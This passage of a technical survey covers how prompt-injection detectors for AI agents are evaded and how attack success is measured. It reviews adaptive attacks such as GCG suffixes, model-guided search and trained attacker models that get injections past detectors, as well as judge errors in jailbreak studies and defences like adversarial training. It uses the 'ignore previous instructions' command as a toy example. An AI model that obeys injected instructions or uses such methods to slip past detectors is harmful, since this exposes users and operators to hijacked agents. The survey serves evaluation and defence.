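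Wen and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes avoid the trade-off. They used GCG to search for a suffix that would lower their activation-based detector's score without stopping the language model, Qwen3-4B, from following the injection. At a 5% FPR, the detector's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.48, and the model still followed the injection. The attack required white-box access to both the model and the detector.

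An attacker without access to gradients can alternate between the two goals. In one attack in *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, a language model rewrites the injection after each failed attempt. It makes the next version less conspicuous if the defence caught the text, and more forceful if the text got through but the target model ignored it. In the invented example, this would move the attacker from the direct order or the vague hint towards the polite request.

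### Searching for texts that pass and work

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences with methods adapted to each one. Four of the defences were detectors: Protect AI's, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The tests used 80 pairs of user and injected tasks from AgentDojo, and an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the injected task.

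Their search is similar to the genetic attacks described earlier. It keeps a collection of past attempts, and a language model writes new versions based on some of them. The search then runs each version through the detector and the agent. A second language model reads the agent's output and rates each attempt from 1 to 10, which distinguishes the failed attempts that came close from those that didn't. The search also receives the detector's score and verdict. It stops after at most 800 queries.

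With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the results were:

| Detector | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

The fixed attack is a standard text from AgentDojo. PIGuard stopped it completely, but the search still succeeded in 71% of cases. When the search succeeded, the detectors raised the median number of queries by 8 to 33. The trade-off between evading the detector and manipulating the agent therefore slowed these attacks but rarely prevented them, at least when the attacker had feedback from both.

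PIGuard was more resistant, but the agent completed only 39% of its tasks with it, compared with 74% without a detector. This fits Liu's finding that PIGuard blocks many harmless tool outputs. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain more resistant if an operator tuned it to a practical false-positive rate. PromptGuard left the agent almost as useful as before but did little to stop either attack.

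The success rate also depends on the agent's model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a detector, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. The rate was 81% with Protect AI's detector, but only because that figure excludes injected tasks that the detector made impossible by removing the information the attacker wanted. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would also raise the success rates against GPT-5 Mini.

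Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine notes about office procedures. They contained no obvious threat or explicit instruction to ignore the user, so a detector could hardly block them without also blocking ordinary business documents. This agrees with Biswas's finding that harmlessly worded instructions inside documents score low.

This search used more information than most attackers would have. Someone who plants an injection in a web page normally sees neither the detector's score nor the agent's output. But anyone can download three of the four detectors, so an attacker could run the search on a similar system and rely on the attack transferring to the target.

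People did at least as well as the search, with less information. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, without telling participants which defences they faced or whether there were any. Participants could watch the agent's actions after each submission. Participants and the search attempted the same 29 scenarios. Participants collectively broke all of them, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the humans because most scenarios had many participants, while the search had only one run. Among participants who attempted all 29, the best broke 75%.

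The competition's results don't show how much each detector helped. For five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it, and for one model the rates were 23.8% with it and 9.3% without. This is probably because different people made the attempts, and some submitted far more often than others. The detector is unlikely to have made the attacks easier.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one part of a defence, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their table supports the claim about unsophisticated attacks for PIGuard and, to a lesser extent, for Protect AI's detector. PromptGuard and Model Armor reduced the success rate of the fixed attack only from 30% to 26% and 28%, respectively. However, this test used a single standard text, and these detectors may stop other common attacks more often.

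Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a language model to attack instead of running a new search for each text. Their attacker sees only the defended model's output. It writes a group of injections, and each one gets a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The training method compares each reward with the others in the group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation.

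Training makes the attacker more likely to produce injections similar to those with a positive A, and less likely to produce ones similar to those with a negative A. If one injection in a group of eight works, its A is 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If none work, every A is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Label-only attackers face the same difficulty against a detector with high recall. PISmith multiplies the A of rare successes by up to five and encourages variety when the injections become too similar. Against a language model trained to resist injections, these changes raised the average success rate of a single attempt from 5% to 87%.

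Yin and colleagues then attacked seven other defences, including PIGuard, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, which checks whether a text can distract a language model from a known task. None both resisted the attacker and left the protected model useful. The ones that resisted best did so by blocking a lot of harmless text, as PIGuard did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The attacker needed only 100 training examples from one question-answering collection, and its attacks on the injection-resistant model also worked on twelve other benchmarks.

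### Detectors released in 2026

Newer detectors catch many more of the injections that attackers have already written. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a deployed browser agent met on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They built 38,675 pairs of web pages, most of them using these injections, in which the two pages are identical except that one contains an injection. This makes it harder for a detector to rely on a page's topic or formatting, a shortcut that Fomin found in classifiers trained on pooled datasets.

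They used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector with 0.8 billion parameters, and compared it with large language models acting as judges. Half of the test pages contain an injection, so the FNRs follow from the published accuracies and FPRs. For pages in HTML, they are:

| Detector | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 22.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 14.3% |
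| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 20% | 4.0% |

The general-purpose models either blocked many harmless pages or missed many injections. Different thresholds might improve the balance, since these models gave only a verdict. BrowseSafe-Guard kept both error rates low, but it had trained on pages from the same collection. Its FNR also rose to 6.2% and its FPR to 7.4% when Chen and colleagues converted the same pages to Markdown, a simpler text format.

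Models often followed injections that they could recognise when asked. The team asked fifteen models to carry out user tasks on pages with injections, and separately asked them whether each page contained an injection. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the separate test. Screening pages in a separate step could therefore stop many injections that the agent would otherwise obey, even if the detector and the agent use the same model.

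Some tests of newer detectors include a simple attempt at evasion. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes a detector for web agents that reasons about a page before giving a verdict. Adding one fixed instruction, addressed to the detector, to malicious pages didn't worsen detection and in some cases improved it. But the appended assurance described earlier raised the FNR of Biswas's judge from 70.8% to 80.9%. WebAgentGuard's result is encouraging, but a fixed instruction is a much easier test than the search by Nasr and colleagues, which adapts to the detector.

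*Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* reports how much the threshold affects another new detector, which screens documents before a language model uses them to answer a question. With other defences in place but without the detector, 42% of undisguised injections succeeded. Adding the detector reduced this to 37% at a threshold of 0.70, 25% at 0.50 and 13% at 0.35.

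Chen and colleagues tested the injections from real websites against seven agents, first in their original form and then with an attacker revising them. The original injections succeeded on only 0.5–4.0% of tasks. The attacker then had up to 64 attempts per task and used the agent's behaviour to improve the injection after each failure. This raised the success rate to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five. These agents had no separate detector, so the figures aren't miss rates for BrowseSafe-Guard. But BrowseSafe-Guard's FNR of 2.1% comes from injections in their original form, so it doesn't show how many the detector would miss if an attacker kept rewriting them.

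## How is attack success measured, and what can the number hide?

Studies that report an attack success rate (ASR) differ in what they count as a success and in the number they divide by. Most research on these problems is about jailbreaks of language models, but much of the arithmetic also applies to injection detectors.

### Four fractions from one experiment

Papers use the same term, ASR, for at least four quantities:

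- overall ASR = altered attacks that pass / all attacks
- conversion ASR = initially blocked attacks that pass once altered / initially blocked attacks
- end-to-end ASR = altered attacks that pass and still work / all attacks
- k-try ASR = targets beaten at least once in k tries / all targets

Suppose a tester has 100 prompt injections, each with its own target, such as getting a model to forward a particular email. The detector blocks 60 and passes 40. The tester then rewrites each injection once, and 54 of the rewrites pass. Of these, 36 are rewrites of injections that had already passed, and 18 are rewrites of injections that the detector had blocked. The language model obeys 24 of the 54. The tester then writes nine more rewrites of each injection, and for 81 targets at least one of the ten rewrites passes.

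| Definition | Fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ASR | 54/100 | 54% |
| Conversion ASR | 18/60 | 30% |
| End-to-end ASR | 24/100 | 24% |
| Ten-try ASR | 81/100 | 81% |

Most of the overall attack success rate (ASR) comes from injections that the detector would have missed anyway. In four cases, the detector missed the original but caught the rewrite. A sensible attacker would rewrite only the injections that the detector caught, which would get 58 through in total, including the 40 that passed without rewriting.

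The conversion ASR measures only the effect of rewriting, so it can make a worse detector look better. A second detector might miss only two of the originals and then 49 rewrites of the other 98. Its conversion ASR would be 50%, against 30% for the first detector, although it would let through only 51 injections instead of 58. The end-to-end ASR is closest to the harm an operator wants to prevent, but it depends on the language model as well as the detector.

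Hackett and colleagues report an overall ASR, while Qu and colleagues report a conversion ASR for their SQL rewrites. Nasr and colleagues count an attack on a target as successful if any of up to 800 queries makes the agent carry out the injected task, which combines the end-to-end and k-try definitions. These three sets of figures are not comparable because they measure success differently.

### Recounting 78 prompts

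An overall attack success rate (ASR) means little without the share of attacks that the detector missed before any change. In tests by Hackett and colleagues, Microsoft's detector caught 70 of 78 unaltered jailbreak prompts (89.74%) and missed 8. For four of the eight word-level algorithms, the reported ASR against this detector is 11.54%, or 9 of 78, a net gain of one prompt. Averaged over all eight algorithms, about ten altered prompts passed, two more than when the prompts were unaltered.

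With a net gain of one, more than one new prompt may have got through, because the changes may also have made some of the eight missed prompts detectable, as in the invented example. Depending on how many became detectable, between one and nine of the 70 prompts that the detector had caught could have passed, for a conversion ASR between 1.4% and 12.9%.

Counts this small also make relative changes look large. When the attacker used an open detector to rank the words, the ASR of one algorithm, TextBugger, rose from 11.54% to 15.38%. The paper lists this as a 33.33% increase, but only three more prompts succeeded.

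The same subtraction is unreliable for the injections, because the two percentages appear to cover different sets of prompts. The detector's baseline detection rate of 58.92% fits 383 of 650 prompts and no whole number out of 476, while the ASR of 63.03% fits 300 of 476. So the baseline apparently includes 174 prompts that the team removed as jailbreaks before running the attacks. The detector may have missed anywhere from none to all of those 174, so the true gain could be anywhere from 7 to 43 percentage points, rather than the 22 found by subtracting the baseline miss rate of 41% from 63%. If the detector caught them at the same rate as the 78 jailbreaks, it missed about 249 of the 476 injections before any change, and the gain was about 11 points. All these counts are inferred from the published percentages.

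### The threshold and the starting payloads

A detector's ASR also depends on how much harmless text it may block. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports how many attacks an encoder catches at three false-positive rates, averaged over three training runs. These are the corresponding shares of missed attacks, with no alteration at all:

| Test data | 1% FPR | 5% FPR | 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
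| Same collections as in training | 45% | 4% | 2% |
| Other collections | 56% | 42% | 37% |

On familiar data, moving the threshold could thus change the overall ASR from 45% to 4% without any change in the attacks. The drop depends on very few inputs, because each familiar test set has only 40 benign prompts. An FPR of at most 1% means blocking none of them, and an FPR of at most 5% means blocking no more than two. An ASR also doesn't show how far below the threshold an attack scored, which the severity in *Confidently Wrong* measures.

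The starting payloads can affect the success rate as much as the threshold does. Qu and colleagues' attack succeeded more than three times as often on one collection of SQL injections as on the other, against the same type of network at the same false positive rate. Some starting texts may not be attacks, in which case the detector is right to pass them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a large comparison of jailbreaks. Its 160 supposedly harmful requests included ten about political activities, and the comparison reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers the borderline or harmless requests may be behaving as its maker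 intended.

### One try or many

If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 2% for one try, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. The attack is no better at the fiftieth try than at the first, but the reported attack success rate (ASR) can be about 32 times as high with fifty tries as with one.

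Chouldechova and colleagues show how comparing ASRs can mislead when methods get different numbers of tries. An earlier paper had reported an ASR of 89% for a method that varies a model's sampling settings, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient-guided search for tokens. But the first method had 392 tries per request, while GCG had one. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its output randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the large comparison had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though with a different automatic judge.

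Changing the number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that keeps rewording a request with one that hides it in a fictional scenario. On one model, the rewording attack led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 answers and the other attack only one, but it trailed by 50 points when each could collect up to five. The change also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

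Each try against an injection detector has to use a new text, because most detectors give the same text the same score every time. Once a text passes, however, repeating it can help the attacker, because the language model behind the detector may respond differently each time.

An attacker can also get more tries by running several algorithms on each input. Hackett and colleagues average the results of their eight word-level algorithms, which measures how well a typical algorithm does, but an attacker would use all eight and keep whatever passes. Against Microsoft's detector, each algorithm got between 9 and 12 of the 78 jailbreaks through, for a total of 81 passes and an average success rate of 13%. That average doesn't show how many jailbreaks would pass if an attacker ran all eight algorithms. It could be as few as 12, if the algorithms succeeded on largely the same prompts, or as many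 as all 78, if they succeeded on different ones.

### Unequal targets and empty results

The formula for repeated tries assumes that every target is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose an attack on 100 targets has an average success chance of 2% per try. If the chance is exactly 2% for each target, the attack will succeed on about 64 of them within fifty tries. If the chance is 20% for ten targets and zero for the other 90, it will succeed on only ten. If it always succeeds on two targets and never on the rest, the ASR stays at 2% however many tries the attacker makes.

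Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for this by assuming that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After many tries, the share of targets still standing then shrinks in proportion to N^−α, where N is the number of tries and α describes how many targets have a chance close to zero. A tester who has measured the ASR after n tries can estimate it for a larger number:

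ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α.

If an attack has succeeded on 60% of the targets after 100 tries each and α is 0.4, it should succeed on about 84% within 1,000 tries. If all the targets were equally hard, the estimate would be 99.99%. In tests on jailbreaks, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per target to predict the ASR after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack had a lower ASR than another after one try but a higher ASR by the fifteenth, so a ranking of attacks is valid only for the number of tries used to produce it.

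The method depends on the shape of the distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth (2026)*, another study of repeated jailbreak attempts, found that attacks succeeded on nearly every try against some targets and rarely or never against many others. No single Beta distribution fitted that pattern. A detector whose misses cluster by payload would produce a similar pattern.

An attack that fails 100 times in a row may still have a true success rate of about 3%. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, all 100 fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is 2.95%. That value of p is the one-sided 95% upper limit. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives an upper limit of 3.6% for the same result because it uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. An attacker with a 3% chance per try would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. To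 bring the one-sided limit down to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 tries without a success.

### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Measuring an end-to-end ASR requires checking whether each attack achieved its goal. A program can do this easily if the injection was supposed to send an email or print a fixed phrase. If the goal is a certain kind of answer, researchers usually use an automatic judge, and the choice of judge can affect the measured ASR more than the choice of attack.

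Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Guarani and translates the answer back. They ran it on three models with 50 requests each. Counting every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model that checked whether each answer was specific and convincing counted four, or 2.7%. The 96% is clearly far too high, since 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model had only translated the request back into English. The 2.7% isn't necessarily the true rate either, because the language model's judgments weren't checked against human labels.

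The effect of a judge's errors is easy to calculate. Let a be the true ASR, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and e the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the reported ASR is on average

h·a + e·(1 − a).

If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 5%, and a judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks but also counts 10% of failed ones as successes, the reported ASR is 14%, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false. Two results aren't necessarily comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In one of the paper's examples, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems with a true ASR of 50%, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because the proportions of missed successes and false successes differ.

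Repeated tries make false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers and its errors are independent, an attack that fails 100 times still has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had marked as harmful. By their counts, people agreed in 1,437 cases, or 22%, although the paper gives 22% as the share that were harmless. In one comparison, an attack that can make up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest attack success rate before they corrected for false successes and the lowest afterwards.

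They also found that four other judges did little better than chance on these answers. The judges may not do as badly on all answers, because the sample contains only answers that one judge had already marked as successful attacks and leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the answers marked as successful are the ones that determine an ASR.

One common correction multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends this for a widely used classifier that had a precision of 83.5% and found 97.4% of the real successes in a set of 596 answers. But precision depends on how common real successes are. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the answers were successes and that the classifier counted about 16% of the failures as successes. If the true ASR were 5%,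 the same classifier would report about 20%, and the correction would lower this only to 17%. Solving the formula above for a gives the right answer, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

Judges can also miss successes. Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of answers that three language models had correctly judged harmful. Depending on the model, between 39% and 88% of the verdicts changed to "not harmful". An agent that apologises and then carries out the injected command could fool a judge in the same way. Nasr and colleagues found automatic raters unreliable and checked all their attacks by hand.

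### Do altered texts still mean the same?

A classifier is not wrong to change its verdict on a text whose meaning has changed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) asked people to compare original texts with versions altered by TextFooler or by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike", and the classifier then called the review negative, as many readers would.

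Morris and colleagues next tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that the changed texts kept their meaning. They required much closer synonyms and much more similar sentences, and they rejected new grammatical errors. Against BERT models on five datasets, the attack success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Dropping the grammar check raised the rate by only one or two points, but dropping the synonym rule raised it to between 53% and 87%.

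The filters also explain why TextFooler's reported results were far better than the genetic search's. TextFooler accepted looser synonyms. When both searches used TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler on 91.1%, though the genetic search needed about 3,200 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler.

These figures are dated, but they show how much of an ASR can come from a loose constraint. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification (2021)* reached a milder conclusion by comparing machine-generated adversarial texts with ones people wrote under similar constraints. Independent raters found the machine-generated texts about as natural and grammatical as the human ones.

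In a newer check by Gao, two people reviewed 80 harmful answers that had fooled a judge after Gao added harmless text around them. All 80 still contained the harmful content, so the attacks had worked, but this was expected because Gao had not changed that content. The reviewers disagreed on five answers, and in two of these a sentence of refusal had misled one reviewer, so human labels need checking too.

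For an injection, however, readers' agreement that a rewrite keeps the original meaning is neither necessary nor sufficient for the attack to work. A rewrite with bad grammar may still control a language model, so filters like those of Morris and colleagues can make an attack look weaker than it is. A careful paraphrase may read the same to a person but have no effect on the model. The only way to tell whether the payload still works is to run it, as Qu and colleagues did when they executed rewritten SQL on test databases.

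### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Many evaluations use a fixed set of attacks that someone collected before the detector existed. Let sᵢ(a) be 1 if text a beats target i and 0 if it doesn't. A fixed test tries one text aᵢ for each of n targets and measures

static ASR = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ(aᵢ).

An attacker who adapts can choose any text within the budget, so the worst case is

worst-case ASR = (1/n) · Σ maxₐ sᵢ(a).

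If aᵢ is among the texts that the attacker could choose, the maximum is at least sᵢ(aᵢ), so the static ASR is a lower bound on the worst case. This holds only for the same targets, detector, threshold and language model. The successes must also be real, because a judge that mistakes failures for successes can push the static ASR above the true worst case.

The ASR can be much higher when attackers search for attacks that work than when a detector is tested on a fixed set. Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injections, had an ASR of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but 96% when Nasr and colleagues ran their search against it in the same setting. For two defences that rely on prompting, the ASR rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. A fixed test is especially misleading if the developers trained on similar attacks, because the detector may have learned to recognise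 little else.

How closely an attack is adapted to a defence depends partly on what the attacker knows. MELON, another defence in the same study, runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent repeats a tool call. The search reached an ASR of 76% without any knowledge of this mechanism and 95% with full knowledge. Even 95% is a lower bound, since a better attacker might succeed more often, and a failed attack shows only that this attacker didn't succeed with this budget.

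Fixed tests are still useful for checking whether a new version of a detector has become worse, because they are easy to run and repeat. They are also useful for estimating how many known attacks will get past the detector if nobody alters them.

### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues ask for a clear definition of success, and both, like Gao, want evidence that the judge is reliable. For an injection detector, a reader also needs to know the threshold and what happened before the attack. A report of an ASR should give:

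- the version of the detector, its threshold, and its FPR on a named set of benign inputs
- the source and number of the starting payloads, and how many of them passed unaltered
- the numerator and denominator of the ASR as counts, with a confidence interval
- the method for checking that altered payloads still work, and the error rates of any automatic judge
- the attacker's access, query budget and knowledge of the defence, and whether the attack adapted to it
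- the ASR at several numbers of tries, for each attack separately and for the best attack on each input

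## Which defences make evasion harder, and at what price?

Defenders can undo evasive rewrites before scoring the text, train the detector on them, or make them harder for attackers to find. These defences work best against rewrites that the defender anticipated, and most of them need more computation or block more harmless text.

### Mapping equivalent spellings to one form

Normalisation converts each input to a standard form before the detector scores it. Two texts with the same standard form get the same score, whatever the detector has learned. For example, lowercasing the keywords and replacing each gap with a single space reduces the harmless query's 27,648 spellings to one.

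*ModSec-AdvLearn* lists seven kinds of rewrites that WAF-A-MoLE applies to SQL. A normaliser can easily undo changes to case, whitespace and comments. Added conditions that never affect the result are harder to remove, because the normaliser has to evaluate an expression to recognise one, and the attacker can make that expression as complicated as they like.

Normalisation takes almost no computation, but it discards information. Randomly mixed capitals are a sign of an attack, and a detector that receives only lowercase text can't use that sign. Replacing Greek or Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble damages ordinary Greek and Russian text. If the normaliser removes something that the database treats as meaningful, the detector scores a different query from the one that runs. An operator can avoid this mismatch by forwarding the cleaned text, but that may repair an injection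 the language model couldn't otherwise have read, as happened in the test of retrieval gates described earlier.

Some disguises are easier to detect than to undo. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) flags encoded text by its low average number of characters per token. A tokenizer breaks encoded text into short pieces, as it does misspelled words. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits 613 characters of plain English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts each letter three places in the alphabet, the same text takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter blocks only the encoded version.

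Zychlinski and Kainan applied five encodings to about 20,000 English prompts. With the best threshold for each of four tokenizers, the filter classified 99.7–99.9% of all texts correctly. For any one tokenizer, the filter's accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings, which suggests that most errors were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. If so, the false-positive rate was between about 0.4% and 1.2%. They chose the thresholds on the same collection, so the filter might do slightly worse on new prompts.

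The filter adds little computation because the application has to tokenize the text anyway. But Chinese and Arabic also give low averages with these tokenizers, so Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer to recognise such scripts. They also propose a sliding window to find encoded passages inside ordinary text, but this requires many tests per input. If each window of harmless text had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless input with 1,000 windows would have a 63% chance of at least one.

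Light misspelling barely changes the average number of characters per token. If five misspelled words each add two tokens to the example, it still averages 4.4, and bringing it below the threshold would take about 82 extra tokens. A paraphrase in correctly spelled English defeats both normalisation and the filter, because normalisation does not turn it back into the original wording and it has an ordinary number of characters per token.

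### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training tries to make the detector right about the worst rewrite of each example, not just the example itself. Let R(xᵢ) be the permitted rewrites of training text xᵢ, yᵢ its label, f_w a detector with weights w, and L the penalty for a wrong score. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

Σᵢ max L(yᵢ, f_w(x′)), with the maximum over all x′ in R(xᵢ).

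The maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the rewrite that the current detector handles worst. Nobody can search all rewrites of a text, so developers run a particular attack and train the detector on the rewrites that attack finds.

*ModSec-AdvLearn* did this for SQL injection. The firewall ModSecurity has 62 standard rules against it, and experts gave each rule a severity from 2 to 5. The firewall adds up the severities of all rules that match a request and blocks the request if the total is too high. The researchers kept the rules but trained models to combine them. They then ran WAF-A-MoLE against each model, added 5,000 rewritten injections to the training data and retrained. For the test, they ran the attack afresh against each finished model, with up to 2,000 queries per injection. These are the shares of injections caught at a 1% FPR on two collections:

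| Detector | First collection, unaltered | First, after attack | Second collection, unaltered | Second, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, best setting | 66.82% | 45.86% | 92.80% | 59.50% |
| Random forest | 87.00% | 64.30% | 99.56% | 87.45% |
| Random forest, adversarially trained | 87.22% | 84.90% | 99.65% | 95.07% |
| Linear model with capped weights | 82.58% | 58.68% | 99.50% | 98.26% |
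| Linear model with capped weights, adversarially trained | 84.15% | 81.84% | 99.65% | 98.41% |

The paper describes its best model on the first collection as 85% more robust than ModSecurity. This is a relative difference, 84.90% against 45.86%, and it reflects both learned weights and adversarial training. Adversarial training alone added about 21 percentage points to the random forest's score. It barely reduced detection of unaltered attacks, but generating the training examples could take up to ten million queries to the detector.

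Capping the weights is a simpler way to pursue the same goal. If an attacker can switch any λ rules on or off, they can change a linear model's sum by at most λ times the largest weight, so a penalty on that weight can replace the search for attacks. Evening out the toy detector's weights earlier worked for the same reason. The cap was enough by itself on the second collection, but on the first, the capped model did worse under attack than the random forest, perhaps because real rewrites switch several rules at once and can't switch each one freely.

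More than a third of the rules matched less often after WAF-A-MoLE's rewrites, and an ordinary linear model had placed most of its positive weight on those rules. Adversarial training shifted the weight to rules that the rewrites didn't affect and to rules that matched only because of the rewrites. Relying on the second group is a weakness, because a detector that recognises the traces of one attack tool may miss an attack that leaves different traces. The training and test attacks both came from WAF-A-MoLE, so the results don't show how the models would do against AdvSQLi's grammar. Some of the rewritten payloads may also have been broken, as many were when Qu and colleagues tested WAF-A-MoLE.

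### An attacker and a detector that train together

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for web agents that was trained against an adapting attacker. The detector reads both a page's HTML and a screenshot of it. The team first trained it on about 178,000 examples, half of them malicious, and then on 10,500 malicious pages that also tried to manipulate the detector. In the last stage, a language model had up to five attempts to get each injection past the detector, with access to the detector's reasoning and a record of what had worked on the same site. A second model discarded attempts that were implausible or no longer pursued the attacker's goal. The team retrained the detector on the successful attempts and repeated the process.

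The second stage made a large difference when a page contained text imitating one of the detector's own verdicts. Without that stage, the larger version of WARD caught as few as 17% of these attacks on one benchmark. The fully trained versions caught all of these attacks in every setting, even though the imitated verdicts in the test weren't in the training data.

Cao and colleagues then ran the adaptive attacker on websites that WARD hadn't trained on. Almost no attack succeeded within five attempts, but the attacker succeeded against 3% to 6% of the targets within ten. The harder test used PIArena, which has a different attacker and covers tasks such as question answering and code completion instead of web pages. Across 1,700 examples, about 3% of attacks succeeded against WARD, compared with 92% against PromptGuard and 46% against DataSentinel. WARD blocked only about 0.25% of the pages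 an agent encountered in ordinary web tasks, while the larger version of WebAgentGuard, a competing detector, blocked 13%.

The PIArena result is the best evidence so far that adversarial training can help against attacks that weren't used in the training. But a detector that blocked everything would have an ASR of zero, and the FPR of 0.25% was measured on web pages, so it doesn't show how often the detector wrongly blocks the texts in PIArena. Ten attempts are also few, since the search by Nasr and colleagues usually needed more than that for its first success against a detector.

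### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Suppose the developer of the toy detector adds the rare synonym for "ignore" to the training data, which raises its weight from 0.1 to 2.0. The detector now scores that version of the command 0.86 and blocks it. The attacker switches to another synonym that still has a weight of 0.1, and the score is 0.475 again. The developer can repeat the attack after each round of training, but this only covers synonyms that the attack program can generate. Training on a fixed set of rewrites uses the maximum over those few instead of over all possible rewrites, so a detector can have a low training error and still miss others.

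Shire and Kim tested detectors on 405 attacks with three kinds of character changes. Their own three detectors, which were trained on the same kinds of changes, caught 96.5–98.8%. ProtectAI-v2 caught 90.6%, and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model caught only 32.4%. That model had caught just 36.9% of ordinary attacks, so the character changes made little difference. Shire and Kim point out that the test measures sensitivity to known changes, not resistance to new ones.

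They found a clearer example of poor generalisation on harmless prompts. To reduce over-defence, they added 419 harmless prompts about security to an encoder's training data. The false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar hand-written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public conversation collections. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no systematic difference. The encoder seems to have learned to recognise this kind of harmless prompt rather than harmlessness in general.

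### Guarantees for a stated set of edits

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no permitted edit changes the verdict. One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that every number in the detector can take. Suppose the toy detector has learned weights between 1.6 and 2.2 for "ignore" and its listed synonyms, between 0.9 and 1.1 for "previous" and its synonyms, and between 1.2 and 1.7 for "instructions" and its synonyms. The lowest possible sum is

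1.6 + 0.9 + 1.2 − 3.0 = 0.7,

which gives a score of 0.67. The detector therefore blocks every combination. With ten synonyms per word, this one calculation covers 1,331 versions.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) applies the same idea to neural networks by passing the bounds from layer to layer. The bounds can become far too wide because the calculation ignores how numbers depend on one another. If a lies between 0 and 1, then a − a is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −1 and 1. Training a network to keep its bounds tight helps, but they still get looser with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) got no usable bound for BERT with this method, so it is unlikely to suit the encoders that most prompt-injection detectors use.

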